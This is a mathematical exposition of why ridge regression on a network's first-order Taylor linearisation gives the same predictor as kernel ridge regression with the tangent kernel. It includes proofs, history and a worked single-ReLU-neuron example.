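# Ridge regression on a linearised neural network and its equivalence to kernel ridge regression

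## Ridge regression, kernels and linearised networks

Ridge regression fits a linear model to data by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. Kernel ridge regression extends the method to functions that are not linear in their inputs by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A neural network's output usually depends nonlinearly on its adjustable numbers, called weights, but the network's first-order Taylor expansion in the weights is a linear model. Ridge regression on that linear model gives exactly the same predictions as kernel ridge regression with a kernel built from the network's gradients.

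The algebra behind this equivalence is short. It also underlies the much stronger claim that a very wide neural network, trained in the ordinary way, is more or less a kernel method, but the algebra alone does not prove that claim.

### The ridge objective

The training data are n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers and each target yᵢ is a number. A featurisation map φ is a fixed function that turns an input into a vector of p features. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, xᵖ⁻¹) for a single number x. A weighted sum of these features can be any polynomial of degree up to p − 1, so it is linear in the weights but not in x.

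The design matrix Φ has the feature vectors of the training inputs as its rows, so it is n × p. For a coefficient vector b, the product Φb holds the model's n predictions on the training inputs. Write r for the n numbers the model has to fit. (In ordinary regression these are just the targets y; for a network they turn out slightly different.) Ridge regression chooses the b that minimises

‖r − Φb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

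where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty ensures a unique solution, which least squares lacks when there are more features than examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) mentions medical studies that record far more genes than patients. When p exceeds n, some nonzero directions v satisfy Φv = 0, so adding a multiple of v to b leaves every training prediction unchanged but may greatly change the prediction on a new input. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives (ΦᵀΦ + λI)b = Φᵀr. At λ = 0, the p × p matrix ΦᵀΦ has rank at most n, so it has no inverse. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ. The smallest is then at least λ, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes, so the inverse exists and the minimiser is unique.

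For example, suppose there is one training example, with features (1, 1) and r = 2. Any b whose entries sum to 2 fits it perfectly, such as (2, 0), (1, 1) or (100, −98). Ridge regression sets both entries to 2/(2 + λ), so as λ shrinks, b tends to (1, 1), the shortest of the perfect fits. Petersen and Zech prove that in general, as λ → 0 (the ridgeless limit), the ridge solution converges to the shortest least-squares solution, with a gap of order λ.

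Throughout, λ multiplies ‖b‖² and the squared error carries no factor of 1/n. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also writes kernel ridge regression this way, while *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) divides the squared error by n. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) includes the 1/n in its opening chapter but drops it in its chapter on kernels. Multiplying an objective by n does not change its minimiser, so a penalty λ′ in the 1/n form corresponds to λ = nλ′. With 1,000 examples, λ′ = 0.01 corresponds to λ = 10, so comparing penalties without converting them can be seriously misleading.

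### Kernels

Any featurisation map induces a kernel, the inner product of two feature vectors:

K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′).

The kernel's values on the training inputs form the n × n matrix ΦΦᵀ, which is usually also written K. More generally, a kernel can be defined without features, as a symmetric function whose matrix of values K on any finite set of inputs is positive semidefinite, meaning that cᵀKc is never negative for any vector c. Inner products of features meet this condition because cᵀΦΦᵀc is the squared length of Φᵀc.

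A kernel also determines a space of functions and a norm on that space. For functions of the form h(x) = φ(x)ᵀb, the norm of h is the length of the shortest b that produces it. Kernel ridge regression minimises the sum of the squared errors (rᵢ − h(xᵢ))² plus λ times the squared norm of h, and its solution predicts

k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r

at a new input x, where k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the n training inputs. In practice one solves for the n numbers α = (K + λI)⁻¹r, one per training example, and predicts with the weighted sum of the αᵢK(x, xᵢ). The number of features p no longer appears. Features enter only through their inner products, so the feature space can even have infinitely many dimensions.

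In the toy case, K is the single number 2. A new input with features (u, v) has k(x) = u + v, so the kernel formula gives the prediction 2(u + v)/(2 + λ). The coefficient vector from before gives the same prediction.

### Linearising a network

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network on input x when its p weights have the values θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. For a weight change b, the first-order Taylor expansion is

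f_lin(x; θ₀ + b) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀb,

with the gradient taken in the weights. This is the linearised network. Its featurisation map is φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀), which has one feature per weight: the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight moves. The kernel of these features is the empirical tangent kernel.

The linearised network is linear in b, apart from the term f(x; θ₀), which does not depend on b. It is still nonlinear in x, because the gradient at x depends on how the network's layers transform x. The linearisation removes only the curvature in the weights.

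"Fixed" features keep the values they have at θ₀, whereas in ordinary training the gradients change as the weights move. The weights θ₀ need not be random. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) raises the option of defining the kernel at pretrained weights, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats regularised fine-tuning as approximately kernel regression, with the gradients at θ₀ as features.

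For a network with one hidden layer one can write the features out. With N hidden neurons,

f(x; θ) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

where wᵢ holds the first-layer weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its second-layer weight, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Differentiating gives two blocks of features:

- for each second-layer weight aᵢ, the single number σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)/√N;
- for each first-layer vector wᵢ, the d numbers aᵢσ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)x/√N.

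That makes N(d + 1) features. A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 101,000 of them.

The common ReLU activation, σ(z) = max(z, 0), illustrates the limits of the linearised model. Its derivative is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the first-layer features of neuron i are proportional to x on one side of a hyperplane and zero on the other. Fitting b changes what the neuron contributes on its active side but cannot move the hyperplane, because wᵢ keeps its starting value inside σ and σ′. Training the actual network can move the hyperplane because it updates wᵢ there too.

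Many authors write the first-layer features as σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)x, including Misiakiewicz and Montanari, who absorb aᵢ into the coefficients. This leaves the ridge penalty unchanged when every aᵢ is +1 or −1, because flipping the sign of a coefficient does not change its square. When the aᵢ differ in size, absorbing them changes the penalty and, in general, the solution.

### Initial residuals and networks that start at zero

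The linearised network already outputs f(xᵢ; θ₀) before any fitting, so the term φ(xᵢ)ᵀb only has to supply the rest. The numbers to fit are therefore the initial residuals

rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀).

The full prediction adds the network's starting output back to the kernel term, giving f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r. A recent application is *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026), which describes a kernel correction to a network's output and solves for it with the same residual targets r.

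Petersen and Zech use the target yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀) + ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)ᵀθ₀, which has an extra term because they solve for the whole weight vector instead of the change b. Without a penalty, the two versions have the same set of best fits. With a penalty, they differ, because penalising ‖b‖² pulls the weights towards θ₀, while penalising the full weight vector pulls them towards zero.

The starting output can leave a mark on the final function. The kernel formula is linear in its targets, so the full prediction splits into the prediction of a network that started at zero, plus

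f(x; θ₀) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹f₀,

where f₀ is the vector of starting outputs on the training inputs. This leftover is the part of the starting function that the kernel fit fails to recover from its values at the training inputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove the ridgeless version. They also show that if the starting function is random with mean zero, the leftover can only add to the expected squared error. Width does not make it go away, because the usual scaling of random weights keeps the starting output at order one however wide the network is. On the Boston house price data (400 training examples, 106 for testing), their formula closely predicted the outputs of a trained network with 100,000 hidden neurons, and starting from zero output gave a much smaller test error. Their starting weights had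 five times the standard spread, which makes for a large starting output, so the size of that gain is probably not typical.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, make the network's initial output exactly zero. They fix half of the second-layer weights at +1 and half at −1, and pair each +1 neuron with a −1 neuron that starts with the same first-layer weights, so the two cancel on every input. Their gradients still contribute to the kernel, because the features of one partner are minus those of the other and the signs are squared in the kernel. Moving the partners' first-layer weights in opposite directions therefore changes the output immediately. The drawback is that the kernel averages over N/2 independent neurons instead of N.

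For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues take the difference of two identical copies of the whole network, divided by √2, so that the initial output is zero. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel is unchanged. Duplicating only the last hidden layer, a "doubling trick" they credit to Chizat and Bach, also gives zero output but alters the kernel. The contribution of the last two layers doubles and that of all earlier layers vanishes, because the backpropagated gradients from the two halves of the duplicated layer cancel at the weights they share. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) also uses a duplicated network, partly because it simplifies the presentation. Misiakiewicz and Montanari cite the existence of such initialisations as their reason for ignoring the difference between y and r from then on.

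### Three claims

The earlier toy case is a network with one ReLU neuron, one input and starting weights a = w = 1. For positive x, f(x; θ₀) = x and the features are (x, x). With the single training example x = 1, y = 3, the starting output is 1, the initial residual is 2 and the features are (1, 1), as before. The phrase "a wide network is a kernel method" covers three separate claims, and this one neuron is enough to distinguish them.

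Ridge regression on the gradient features gives exactly the same predictions as kernel ridge regression with the kernel those features define. This can be proved for any number of neurons and any λ > 0, whether or not the linearised network resembles a trained network.

**The infinite-width approximation.** At random starting weights, the empirical tangent kernel is an average over N random neurons, and it approaches a fixed kernel as N grows. The single-neuron kernel approximates that limit poorly. If a and w are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, half the neurons are inactive at x = 1, so the average kernel value there is 1, compared with 2 for the single neuron. With λ = 1 and the residual held at 2, the correction at x = 1 is 4/3 with the one-neuron kernel and 1 with the averaged one. Limit theorems are the right evidence for the approximation, preferably with error bounds at finite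 width, because Misiakiewicz and Montanari caution that convergence at each pair of inputs does not by itself establish how large N has to be.

**The approximation of a trained network.** In the ridgeless limit the toy fit is b = (1, 1), and the linearised network outputs 1 + 2 = 3 at x = 1, matching the target. The same weight change in the real network makes both weights 2, so it outputs 4. The extra 1 is the product of the two weight changes, which the Taylor expansion drops. Training the real network would end at different weights, because it uses the real output. Whether those weights are near the linearised solution depends on how far they have to move from their initial values. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) uses the name "lazy training" for the case where the model behaves like its linearisation. Showing that a trained network is in this case requires theorems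 that state when the weights stay close enough to their initial values, and experiments on networks that people use in practice.

Bartlett and colleagues describe infinitely wide two-layer networks that follow their linearisation under one scaling of the output but depart from it under another, so width alone does not determine whether a network follows its linearisation.

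## Proof that the two solves give the same predictor

The normal equations of ridge regression, (ΦᵀΦ + λI)b = Φᵀr, have one unknown per weight, while the kernel system, (K + λI)α = r, has one per training example. For every λ > 0, the two systems give the same prediction at every input. The shortest proof relies mainly on the associativity of matrix multiplication.

### The push-through identity

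The product ΦᵀΦΦᵀ is the same whichever pair one multiplies first, so Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ) = (ΦᵀΦ)Φᵀ. Adding λΦᵀ to both sides and factoring gives

Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI) = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ,

where I is the n × n identity on the left and the p × p identity on the right. Multiplying by (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ from the left and by (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹ from the right turns this into the push-through identity,

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

According to *Matrix facts*, Lall's slides for a Stanford course, the name comes from the way a matrix goes in at one end of the inverse and comes out at the other.

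The last step needs both inverses to exist. They do when λ > 0, because adding λI raises every eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ and ΦᵀΦ to at least λ. Zhdanov and Kalnishkan, in *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression*, make the same point for an arbitrary kernel, where K + λI is positive definite because K is positive semidefinite. The argument does not depend on rank, so it holds even if the training set contains duplicates or the features are redundant, and whether n or p is larger. Columbia University's *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) state the identity for every matrix and every positive λ.

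Lall's slides show that I + AB is invertible exactly when I + BA is, for any matrices A and B for which both products are defined. Dividing ΦᵀΦ + λI and ΦΦᵀ + λI by λ puts them in this form, so for any nonzero λ either both are invertible or neither is. This can fail at λ = 0, because when p > n, ΦᵀΦ is never invertible but ΦΦᵀ may well be.

The predictor now follows in four lines. Starting from the linearised network and putting in the ridge solution for b,

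f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)ᵀb
= f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀr
= f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)ᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹r
= f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r.

The third line applies the push-through identity. The fourth uses the definition of the kernel, since the i-th entry of Φφ(x) is φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(x) = K(xᵢ, x). Every step is an equality and x is arbitrary, so the two predictors agree on new inputs as well as on the training data. The proof doesn't depend on the width of the network or on anything else specific to neural networks.

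### Why n numbers are enough

The identity proves that the formulas agree, but it gives little idea why a problem with p unknowns should need only n numbers. The normal equations themselves are more helpful here. Moving ΦᵀΦb to the right-hand side leaves

λb = Φᵀ(r − Φb).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the n training feature vectors, and the weights are the errors that remain after the fit. Since λ is not zero, b must have the form Φᵀα, with α = (r − Φb)/λ. Substituting Φᵀα for b in this definition of α gives λα = r − ΦΦᵀα, or

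(K + λI)α = r.

This is the sample-space system, derived without assuming that b is a combination of training features. For a linearised network, b is the fitted weight change, so the fitted weight change is a weighted sum of the n training gradients. It therefore lies in a subspace of dimension at most n, however many weights the network has, and has no component in any direction orthogonal to all the training gradients.

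Each αᵢ is the residual on example i divided by λ. An example that the model fits exactly has αᵢ = 0 and so contributes nothing to the prediction.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1998), in *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables*, derive the same system with Lagrange multipliers. They treat the n errors as unknowns and minimise the penalty plus the squared errors, with one constraint per example, each with its own multiplier, tying the error to the coefficients. Setting the derivatives to zero makes the coefficient vector a combination of the training inputs and each multiplier twice the error at its example. Their multipliers are therefore 2λ times the αᵢ here. They add that the derivation allows a penalty parameter of zero and so includes ordinary least squares. This claim is slightly too broad, because their expression for the coefficients divides by the penalty parameter,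 and when it is zero their final formula requires K to be invertible.

### A single neuron solved both ways

A single ReLU neuron with a bias is small enough to solve by hand. Let

f(x) = a·max(0, wx + c),

with starting weights (a, w, c) = (1, 1, 0), so that the network outputs x for positive x. The training inputs are 1 and 2, with targets 4 and 2. The starting outputs are 1 and 2, so r = (3, 0).

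At a positive input x, the derivatives with respect to a, w and c are x, x and 1. The training inputs 1 and 2 therefore have feature vectors (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1), and their inner products give K = [[3, 5], [5, 9]]. We set λ = 1.

In parameter space the system has three unknowns:

ΦᵀΦ + I = [[6, 5, 3], [5, 6, 3], [3, 3, 3]], Φᵀr = (3, 3, 3).

The right-hand side equals the last column of the matrix, so b = (0, 0, 1).

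In sample space the system has two unknowns, with K + I = [[4, 5], [5, 10]] and right-hand side (3, 0). Its solution is α = (2, −1). Summing the training features weighted by α gives 2(1, 1, 1) − (2, 2, 1) = (0, 0, 1), the same b.

At x = 3, the starting output is 3 and the features are (3, 3, 1), so the parameter-space correction is 1. The kernel values between 3 and the two training inputs are 7 and 13, so the sample-space correction is 2·7 − 13 = 1. Both solves give a prediction of 3 + 1 = 4.

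The fitted outputs on the training inputs are 2 and 3 against targets of 4 and 2, so the errors are 2 and −1, which equal λα as required. Zhdanov and Kalnishkan show that the smallest value of the ridge objective is λrᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r, which here is 3·2 = 6. Adding up the objective directly also gives 6, with 4 + 1 from the squared errors and 1 from the penalty.

The real network with weights (1, 1, 1) outputs max(0, x + 1), which is 4 at x = 3 too, but this is luck. For general λ,

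b = 3(λ − 1, λ − 1, λ + 4)/(λ² + 12λ + 2),

so λ = 1 happens to be the one value at which the fit changes only the bias. The two models already differ at some negative inputs. At x = −0.5 the real network outputs 0.5, while the linearised one outputs 0 whatever b is, because all three features vanish where the neuron started inactive.

### Singular values and the ridgeless limit

The singular value decomposition Φ = USVᵀ gives a second proof of the identity, one direction at a time, and shows how ridge regression acts on the targets. If Φ has rank k, then U has k orthonormal columns uⱼ with n entries each, V has k orthonormal columns vⱼ with p entries each, and S is diagonal with positive entries sⱼ, the singular values. Each uⱼ is a pattern of outputs on the training set, and vⱼ is the direction in weight space that produces it, since Φvⱼ = sⱼuⱼ. Similarly, Φᵀuⱼ = sⱼvⱼ.

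Apply both sides of the push-through identity to uⱼ. On the left, Φᵀ turns uⱼ into sⱼvⱼ, and the p × p inverse divides that by sⱼ² + λ. On the right, the n × n inverse divides uⱼ by sⱼ² + λ, and Φᵀ then turns uⱼ into sⱼvⱼ. Either way the result is

sⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ) · vⱼ.

Both sides send any vector orthogonal to all the uⱼ to zero, so they agree on everything. Multiplying by Φ once more gives the fitted values on the training set,

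Φb = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ) · (uⱼᵀr) uⱼ.

Ridge regression splits r into the patterns uⱼ and multiplies each part by a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. Kernel ridge regression has the same factors because the sⱼ² are the nonzero eigenvalues of both ΦΦᵀ and ΦᵀΦ.

For the single neuron, the eigenvalues of K are 6 ± √34, about 11.83 and 0.17. The eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue, roughly (0.49, 0.87), raises both outputs together. The other eigenvector, roughly (0.87, −0.49), raises the output at input 1 and lowers it at input 2. With λ = 1, the shrinkage factors are 0.92 and 0.14. The residual vector (3, 0) lies mostly along the second eigenvector, with components of 1.48 and 2.61 along the first and second. Ridge regression shrinks these to 1.36 and 0.38, so the fitted correction on the training inputs is (1, 1), far from (3, 0).

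As λ → 0, every factor sⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ) tends to 1/sⱼ, and b tends to

Φ⁺r, where Φ⁺ = VS⁻¹Uᵀ.

The limit Φ⁺r, where Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ, is a least-squares solution because ΦΦ⁺r is the projection of r onto the outputs that the features can produce. It is also the shortest such solution, because it lies in the span of the vⱼ, and any vector that can be added to it without changing the training predictions is orthogonal to that span. The factors 1/sⱼ and sⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ) differ by λ/(sⱼ(sⱼ² + λ)), or about λ/sⱼ³ when λ is small. The penalty is therefore negligible only if λ is small compared with the smallest sⱼ².

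If the training feature vectors are linearly independent, then K is invertible and Φ⁺ = ΦᵀK⁻¹. The ridgeless predictor is then f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r, which fits every target exactly. If the vectors are dependent, as they always are when n > p or when a training input occurs twice, K has no inverse. The pseudoinverse K⁺ replaces K⁻¹, and the two solves still agree because ΦᵀK⁺ = Φ⁺. Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, derive predictions on new data through the singular value decomposition in the same way. *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* allows λ = 0 in its kernel solve only if the solve is numerically stable, since the full solve includes directions with very small singular values.

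For the neuron, the limit is α = (13.5, −7.5) and b = (−1.5, −1.5, 6). The squared length of b has grown from 1 to 40.5, and the direction with the small singular value accounts for 40.3 of that. The linearised network now matches both targets. At x = 3 the correction is −4.5 − 4.5 + 6 = −3 in parameter space and 13.5·7 − 7.5·13 = −3 in sample space, so both solves give a prediction of 0.

The same weight change takes the real network to (a, w, c) = (−0.5, −0.5, 6), where it outputs −2.25 at x = 3. On the training inputs it outputs −2.75 and −2.5, against targets of 4 and 2. The identity is exact only for the linearised model, and it holds here even though the linearisation is useless for describing the network at its new weights.

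### Woodbury's formula and the history of the dual form

Textbooks often get the sample-space solution from Woodbury's formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after someone adds a product of two thin matrices to it. For ridge regression it reads

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹Φ].

Multiplying the push-through identity by Φ from the right and writing ΦᵀΦ on the left-hand side as (ΦᵀΦ + λI) − λI gives Woodbury's formula for (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹. Higham (2020), in *What Is the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury Formula?*, also derives Woodbury's general formula from the push-through identity, which he gets from the associative law. Gundersen, in *Comparing Kernel Ridge with Gaussian Process Regression*, instead derives push-through from Woodbury. Each implies the other, so which one to give as the reason for the equivalence is mostly a matter of taste. However, Woodbury's formula gives the whole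 p × p inverse, which is needed to estimate the predictor's uncertainty but not to compute the predictor itself.

The formula predates Woodbury's 1950 report. Hager (1989), in *Updating the Inverse of a Matrix*, traces it to papers by Duncan in 1944 and Guttman in 1946. Duncan's is also the earliest printed source that Higham knows. Both papers presented the formula as a fact about partitioned matrices, and it attracted little attention. In 1949 Sherman and Morrison published an abstract on how an inverse changes when one column of the matrix changes, and this practical question attracted more interest. Plackett derived the formula independently in 1950 while working out how to update a least-squares estimate when new data arrive.

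The origin of the sample-space form of ridge regression is similarly unclear. Zhdanov and Kalnishkan credit the kernel version to Saunders and colleagues, but Saunders and colleagues wrote in 1998 that statisticians already knew the dual form and usually derived it by matrix manipulation. They added that the prediction formula was well known in kriging, a geostatistical method for estimating a quantity between the places where it has been measured. They modelled their derivation on Vapnik's work on support vector machines. Vapnik had treated a more general problem, but they write that he did not reach the closed formula because he was mainly interested in losses that ignore small errors.

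They added the combination with kernel functions, at a time when others were still computing directly in the feature space. They tested it on the Boston house price data, using 401 training examples in each of 100 random splits. For a polynomial kernel of degree five, they put the size of the feature space at 371,293 parameters, while the sample-space system had 401 unknowns. The average squared test error ranged from 10.44 for polynomial kernels to 7.69 for a kernel built from splines on subsets of the variables. These errors measure how well each kernel suits house prices, but the identity holds regardless of how well a kernel predicts them.

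### The same result for functions

Both solves so far produce either a coefficient vector or weights on training examples. But kernel ridge regression optimizes over functions, so to connect it with ridge regression we have to construct the function space associated with the kernel.

Let H be the set of functions h(x) = bᵀφ(x), where b is any coefficient vector. Different vectors may give the same function. With the neuron's features (x, x, 1), for example, both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give h(x) = x. As before, the norm ‖h‖ is the length of the shortest b that gives h, and this b is unique. Two vectors give the same function when their difference v satisfies vᵀφ(x) = 0 at every possible input x, so subtracting from b its projection onto the space of all such v gives the shortest vector. For the neuron, a function mx + c on the positive inputs has squared norm m²/2 + c², because the shortest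 b divides the slope m equally between the first two coefficients.

The inner product of two functions in H is the inner product of their shortest coefficient vectors. Now fix an input x and consider K(x, ·), the kernel as a function of its second argument. Its coefficient vector is φ(x), which is already the shortest one, since φ(x) is orthogonal to every redundant direction v. So for any h in H with shortest vector b,

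⟨h, K(x, ·)⟩ = bᵀφ(x) = h(x).

Taking the inner product of h with K(x, ·) reproduces the value of h at x, so H is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A Hilbert space is a complete vector space with an inner product, and it can have infinite dimension. In slides, Kalnishkan (2012) describes H as the set of regressors in a feature space.

The equivalence is now almost immediate. Group the coefficient vectors by the function they produce. All the vectors in a group have the same training errors, and the smallest penalty in the group is λ‖h‖². Minimising the ridge objective over b therefore gives the same function as minimising

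Σᵢ (rᵢ − h(xᵢ))² + λ‖h‖²

over h in H. For a linearised network h is the correction to the starting output, so the penalty measures how far the fitted function moves from the starting one. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) writes the problem in this form, with a penalty on the distance in H between the network's full output and its output at the starting weights.

The norm also has a fairly concrete meaning. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as Columbia University's slides point out,

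|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

A function with a small norm cannot take very different values at two inputs with similar features. In a linearised network, two inputs have similar features when changing the weights affects the output in much the same way at both.

### The representer theorem

By the representer theorem, the minimiser is always a weighted sum of the n functions K(x₁, ·), …, K(xₙ, ·), even when H has far more than n dimensions. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved the original version, for squared error.

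The proof uses only orthogonality. Take any h in H and write it as g + q, where g is a weighted sum of the K(xᵢ, ·) and q is orthogonal to all of them. At a training input, the reproducing property gives

q(xᵢ) = ⟨q, K(xᵢ, ·)⟩ = 0.

So q has no effect on the training errors. It does add to the penalty, because ‖h‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖q‖². Dropping q always lowers the objective unless q was zero to begin with, and therefore the minimiser has no such part. (Squared error hardly matters in this argument, which is why versions of the theorem exist for other losses.)

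With h = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, ·), the values on the training inputs are Kα and the squared norm is αᵀKα, so we minimise ‖r − Kα‖² + λαᵀKα over α ∈ ℝⁿ. The gradient is 2K[(K + λI)α − r], so α = (K + λI)⁻¹r is a minimiser, which gives the same predictor as before. If K is singular, other α also minimise the expression, but they give the same function. The difference c between any two minimisers satisfies Kc = 0, so the function that c defines has squared norm cᵀKc = 0.

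Groenen and Greenacre write the penalty without α, as ‖b‖² = ηᵀK⁺η, where η is the vector of fitted values on the training set. In general, ηᵀK⁺η is the squared length of the shortest b with those fitted values. The ridge solution is this shortest b, because b = Φᵀα has no component that leaves the training predictions unchanged.

Nothing in the orthogonality proof depends on the number of features. The functions K(xᵢ, ·) span a space of at most n dimensions even when H has infinitely many, so the split into g and q always exists. Columbia University's slides give a standard example. For a single input variable, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) is the inner product of the infinitely many features

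e^(−x²/2) · xʲ/√(j!), j = 0, 1, 2, …

No computer can store a coefficient for each of them, but α has only n entries.

The theorem also applies to the infinite-width tangent kernel. In the limit, the average over N neurons becomes an expectation over the random weights of a neuron, and an expectation of products is also an inner product. Kernel ridge regression with the limiting kernel is therefore exactly ridge regression on infinitely many features. The theorem does not establish how close the resulting predictor is to that of a finite network.

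### What the kernel leaves open

Suppose we replace every feature vector φ(x) by Qφ(x), where Q is an orthogonal p × p matrix, such as a rotation. Since QᵀQ = I, the inner products do not change, so K, k(x) and every prediction stay the same for every λ. But the ridge coefficients change from b to Qb. Many coefficient vectors are therefore compatible with the same kernel, and we cannot determine the size of any single coefficient from the kernel values alone.

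The kernel does not determine the number of features. Rotating the neuron's first two features turns (x, x, 1) into (√2·x, 0, 1), and the ridgeless solution becomes roughly (−2.12, 0, 6). On positive inputs the middle feature is always zero, so dropping it leaves a two-parameter model with the same kernel, 2xx′ + 1, as the three-parameter linearised network. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues give 13⁵ as the number of features for their polynomial kernel, but the kernel can be built from fewer. Their figure counts ordered products of five of the 13 variables, so x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ would be separate entries. Merging duplicates and weighting them suitably gives the degree-five kernel with 8,568 features, one for each distinct product of at most five variables.

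For a network this ambiguity has consequences. The neuron can lower its slope by changing a, by changing w, or by changing both, and the linearised model treats these as interchangeable. Three weight changes that give identical linearised outputs do very different things to the real network:

| Change in (a, w, c) | Squared length | Linearised output at x = 1, 2, 3 | Real output at x = 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
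| (−1.5, −1.5, 6) | 40.5 | 4, 2, 0 | −2.75, −2.5, −2.25 |
| (0, −3, 6) | 45 | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| (−3, 0, 6) | 45 | 4, 2, 0 | −14, −16, −18 |

The second change leaves a at 1, and the real network is linear in w and c as long as the neuron is active, so its outputs match the linearised ones exactly. Ridge regression still selects the first change because it is shorter. Anyone with the gradients can compute b = Φᵀα and read off its entries. But in a case like this, the penalty alone determines how the change is split between a and w, because the data constrain only the sum of the changes to a and w.

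Groenen and Greenacre regard the loss of interpretable coefficients as a major drawback of kernel methods. Their remedy, which applies exactly when there are at least as many original input variables as observations, is to rewrite the fitted values as a weighted sum of those variables, with a penalty adjusted to match. The rewriting is correct, but it probably explains less than they hope. When the n × d input matrix has rank n, a weighted sum of the variables can match any fitted values, and at new inputs it will generally differ from the kernel predictor. The coefficients also belong to the input variables, so they would not show how a network divides a change among its weights.

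### The Gaussian-process reading

The same formula has a Bayesian interpretation. If the entries of b have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the correction φ(x)ᵀb is a Gaussian process with covariance function K, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. If the residuals r also contain independent normal noise of variance σ², the mean of the correction given the data is k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r, which is the kernel ridge correction with λ = σ². *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) credits this equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970) and writes the condition as λ = σ²/n because it averages the squared error over the examples. Saunders and colleagues use other variances, but only the ratio of noise variance to prior variance affects the mean. The prior is on the unknown weight change b, and the starting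 weights θ₀ are fixed.

Gundersen notes that the Gaussian process also quantifies uncertainty, which kernel ridge regression does not. The posterior variance of the correction is K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x), which can be rewritten with the p × p inverse using Woodbury's formula. For the neuron with σ² = 1, the correction at x = 3 has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.4. These values are only illustrative, because the example uses two data points and an invented prior.

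Zhdanov and Kalnishkan use this reading to prove a fact that does not involve probability. They predict each residual from the ones before it and divide the squared error by 1 + d/λ, where d is the posterior variance just before that residual is observed. The sum of these terms equals the minimum of the ridge objective. In the neuron example, the prediction for the first residual is 0, with d = 3, and the term is 9/4. For the second, the prediction is 3.75, with d = 2.75, and the term is 3.75. The total is 6, as before.

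## Conditions on the penalty, the loss and the training method

The proof covers only a fit with squared error, the penalty λ‖b‖², a single output and an exact solve. People who train networks routinely change all four. Most of these changes still give a kernel predictor for the linearised model, though often with a different kernel or different targets.

### Weighted penalties and layer-wise step sizes

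Suppose the penalty is λbᵀS⁻¹b, where S is a symmetric positive definite p × p matrix. With a diagonal S, each weight has its own penalty, and a larger entry makes that weight cheaper to move. Substituting b = S^(1/2)c turns the objective into

‖r − ΦS^(1/2)c‖² + λ‖c‖²,

which is ordinary ridge regression on the features S^(1/2)φ(x). Their kernel is

K_S(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀSφ(x′),

so everything proved for K also holds for K_S. The fitted weight change is b = SΦᵀα, with α = (K_S + λI)⁻¹r.

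S usually has one number per layer. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, write the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer as K₁ + K₂, one term per layer of weights. If S multiplies the layers by s₁ and s₂, the kernel becomes s₁K₁ + s₂K₂, so a network has no single tangent kernel until the relative scale of its layers is fixed. Misiakiewicz and Montanari put a penalty λ on the second layer and λ/s on the first. As s → 0 the first layer freezes, which leaves the kernel of a network that trains only its output weights. In the one-neuron example with λ = 1, setting the bias's entry in S to 4 changes the prediction at x = 3 from 4 to about 3.2.

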